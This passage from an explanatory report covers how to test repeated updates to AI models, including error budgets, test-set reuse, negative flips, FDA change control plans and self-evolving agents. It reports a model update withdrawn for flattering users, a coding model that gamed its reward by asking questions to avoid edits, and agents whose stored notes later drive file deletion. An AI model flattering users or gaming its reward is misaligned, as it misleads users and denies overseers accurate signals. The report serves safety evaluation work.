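4. Score both versions on the same newly drawn examples. Adopt the candidate only if the test shows an improvement at level α_k.
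5. Treat the reserved part as spent even if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted. Continue from whichever version is now in use.

With δ = 0.05, the limits δ/[k(k + 1)] on the chance of a false acceptance are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042 for the first three tests. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the limits add up to no more than 0.05, even for an endless series of tests. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee holds even if the tests aren't independent.

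Later tests have to be stricter and therefore need more data. For a simple test on scores between 0 and 1, a sufficient number of examples is

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true improvement and β is the chance of missing it. To detect a two-point improvement 80% of the time, the first test needs about 51,000 examples, the tenth 82,000 and the hundredth 113,000. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, the last test of the year would be number 1,752 and would need about 151,000. The requirement per test therefore grows slowly, but the year's tests would need roughly 240 million examples altogether. More efficient tests would need fewer.

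Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence each test can provide is capped, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, so progress eventually stops. In one of their simulations, a test with at most 512 observations detected a modest improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% significance level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level allotted to the tenth test.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

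Testing on new data made more difference in these experiments than dividing the error budget. The first experiment adjusted the settings of a program that calculates integrals over 40 rounds. When the system adopted any change that did better on eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, and the final program solved 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test in each round did equally well and used slightly fewer comparisons.

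The budget did reduce errors in four simulations with noisier results. At most 0.2% of runs included a false acceptance, compared with between 3% and 4% when each of the 40 rounds used an ordinary 5% test. But the budget also rejected more of the useful changes, which lowered final performance and raised costs in all four. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage.

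The 64% figure is a worst case because it assumes that every update is harmful and has the full 5% chance of passing. In the simulations, many of the changes were useful, and screening removed some of the others before the test. An error budget is probably worthwhile mainly when harmful proposals are common or a single mistake would do serious damage.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real neural network, a small image classifier. The first update raised accuracy on separate audit images from 65.4% to 77.4% and passed the test. The second scored 0.4 points higher on the development data but showed no improvement in 25,000 test comparisons, so the system kept the first. The trial shows that the procedure can run, but two updates are too few to show how well it works over a long series.

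The guarantee covers only the average of one chosen score. If that score measures coding ability, an update can pass even though the model gets worse at refusing harmful requests. Even a good average safety score can hide rare, severe failures. A developer could instead use the budget to test whether the rate of harmful compliance is still below a fixed ceiling. The same proof would apply, and small losses across updates couldn't add up to exceed the ceiling. The model must not be able to alter the test or reset the budget, especially when a system proposes its own updates.

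### Reusing the same test set

A test set becomes less informative each time a developer uses its results to choose the next update. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer tests them on the same 500 examples. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 92.5% on average. The developer will release the candidate with that score as an improvement, although it is no better than the rest.

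The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes this effect in *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*. When researchers repeatedly retrained several kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset, measured performance rose well above the models' true performance.

They then used a method called Thresholdout, which limits what developers learn from the test data. It reports a model's score on the training data unless that score differs clearly from the test score, in which case it reports the test score with random noise added. This reduced the bias but made the results less precise. Jean Feng and colleagues also worked on this problem in *Sequential Algorithmic Modification with Test Data Reuse* (2022).

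Another option is to draw new random samples from one large pool. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, both tests drew from the same pool of 49,968 images, so the guarantee applied to accuracy on that pool and not to images in general. The team kept another 12,804 images for an audit after all the decisions had been made.

A developer could similarly test refusals on a private set of harmful requests and tell the training team only whether each update passed. Even a pass or fail reveals a little about the set, so the developer would still need to replace it occasionally. Public collections such as HarmBench offer less protection, because anyone can train on them.

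### When the average improves but some cases get worse

An update can raise average accuracy and still break requests that used to work. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a negative flip. Here is an example with 1,000 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 negative flips |
| Old version wrong | 100 positive flips | 100 |

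Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 test requests from 80% to 84%, but 60 requests that worked before now fail. These new failures are called negative flips, and the same gain in accuracy could have come with anywhere from none to 160 of them. Published negative flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all cases, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 7.5%.

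An error budget for average improvement doesn't limit these flips. The update that Wu and colleagues accepted fixed 3,941 wrong answers in 25,000 comparisons but made 954 correct answers wrong. The update they rejected fixed 401 and made 405 wrong, so the average barely moved although about 800 answers changed.

Negative flips are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in language tasks after even the slightest changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. Flips were more frequent when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, as is typical with small, targeted updates. Rates were especially high for summarisation, partly because any drop in an answer's score, however small, counts as a flip.

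Earlier methods for reducing negative flips distilled the old model into the new one or combined several models. *MUSCLE* trains a compatibility adapter for the new model. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1%. Across the tasks, the new models mostly kept their improvements. *FlipGuard* (2024) extends the idea to training on preferences between answers by adding a constraint against regressions. These methods would probably protect refusals only if the cases they preserve include harmful requests.

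Developers have to run the old and new versions on the same cases, because they can't reliably predict which cases will flip and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no warning sign in models' outputs that worked consistently. For safety, the most important cases to test are faults that earlier updates repaired, because an old jailbreak can start working again even while the overall attack success rate falls.

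### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways but still had to withdraw it for flattering users. One weakness was that training and testing relied on similar evidence. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company then tried the model on a small group of users and judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

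The rules for blocking a release were also too narrow. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to release. It gave users' good ratings more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned trials with volunteers for some updates. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

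### Releasing a new version every five hours

Cursor has much less time to find faults. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with its coding model, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. Cursor works this fast partly so that the training data come from the current model or a very recent one. In a trial of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

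Besides the invalid tool commands described earlier, the team found through monitoring that the model had learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. The reward penalized bad code but not missing code, so asking was never penalized. The model would have edited less and less if the team had not changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because each trick shows the team a flaw in the reward. This is plausible for a coding assistant that stops editing, since users soon notice, but less convincing for faults that users like, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

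Frequent releases also make gradual decline harder to see. Cursor tests each version for significant regressions before releasing it. But if every release lost 0.1 points on some measure, ordinary tests would probably miss each loss, and the total would reach ten points after three weeks. Jackson and colleagues don't mention regularly comparing new versions with a fixed version from a month earlier, which would make the decline obvious.

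### Planned changes to medical software

FDA lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update follows the plan and meets its criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

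The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the tests in detail. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but they address most of the problems above:

- **Gradual loss:** Compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- **Combined effects:** Assess how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.
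- **Repeated attempts:** Record every failure and don't release the update. Test again only if the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
- **Test reuse:** Keep test data away from developers, and explain how repeated use will not bias the results.

Without the rule on repeated attempts, a manufacturer could keep testing until an update passed, and would eventually get almost anything approved. If a device has improved a great deal, a series of small losses could still take it back to its original level without failing either of the two comparisons. The stricter rule from Feng and colleagues would prevent this because it compares each update with every approved version.

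FDA also limits gradual loss of safety from one product to the next. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version from before any planned changes, as officials explained in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, and that no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

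Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. Monitoring after release also has gaps. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline in performance, because manufacturers don't have to report it.

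### When weights, edits and memories all change

Testing is harder when a system has several parts that can change. Ten optional adapters, edits or prompts can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a part that works well alone may fail when combined with others, as the toxicity and bias patches did. A developer can rarely test every combination. It can at least test the exact combination it plans to release, and repeat the main safety tests whenever any part changes.

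An agent that learns from its own experience also changes between releases. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues recommend tracking each piece of stored information as it moves through the system. For example, an agent might read a note on a website, save it as a memory, turn the memory into a rule, and later use that rule to decide which files to delete. The note may have been harmless when the agent first read it, but it became dangerous once it affected what the agent deleted.

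An agent that is allowed to store a change should not automatically be allowed to act on it. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should check safety when an agent saves a change and again when it uses the change. That requires a record of where each change came from, what the agent may use it for, why the agent kept it and what evidence counted against it. Developers also need to know which memories or rules the agent later derived from the change, or they can't remove all of its effects.

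Useful changes need these checks too. An agent tends to keep whatever helped it finish a task, but success on that task is weak evidence that the same method is safe elsewhere. The survey cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make web-browsing agents and robots less safe. If an agent repeatedly keeps methods this way, its safety can gradually decline even if no single release is faulty.

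Showing that a repair worked is also harder than showing that an attack did. One success proves that an attack is possible, but a repair has to hold wherever the agent could use the faulty information again. A test right after the repair may show only that the agent has stopped misbehaving for now, so Chen and colleagues recommend letting it continue learning and then testing whether the fault returns.
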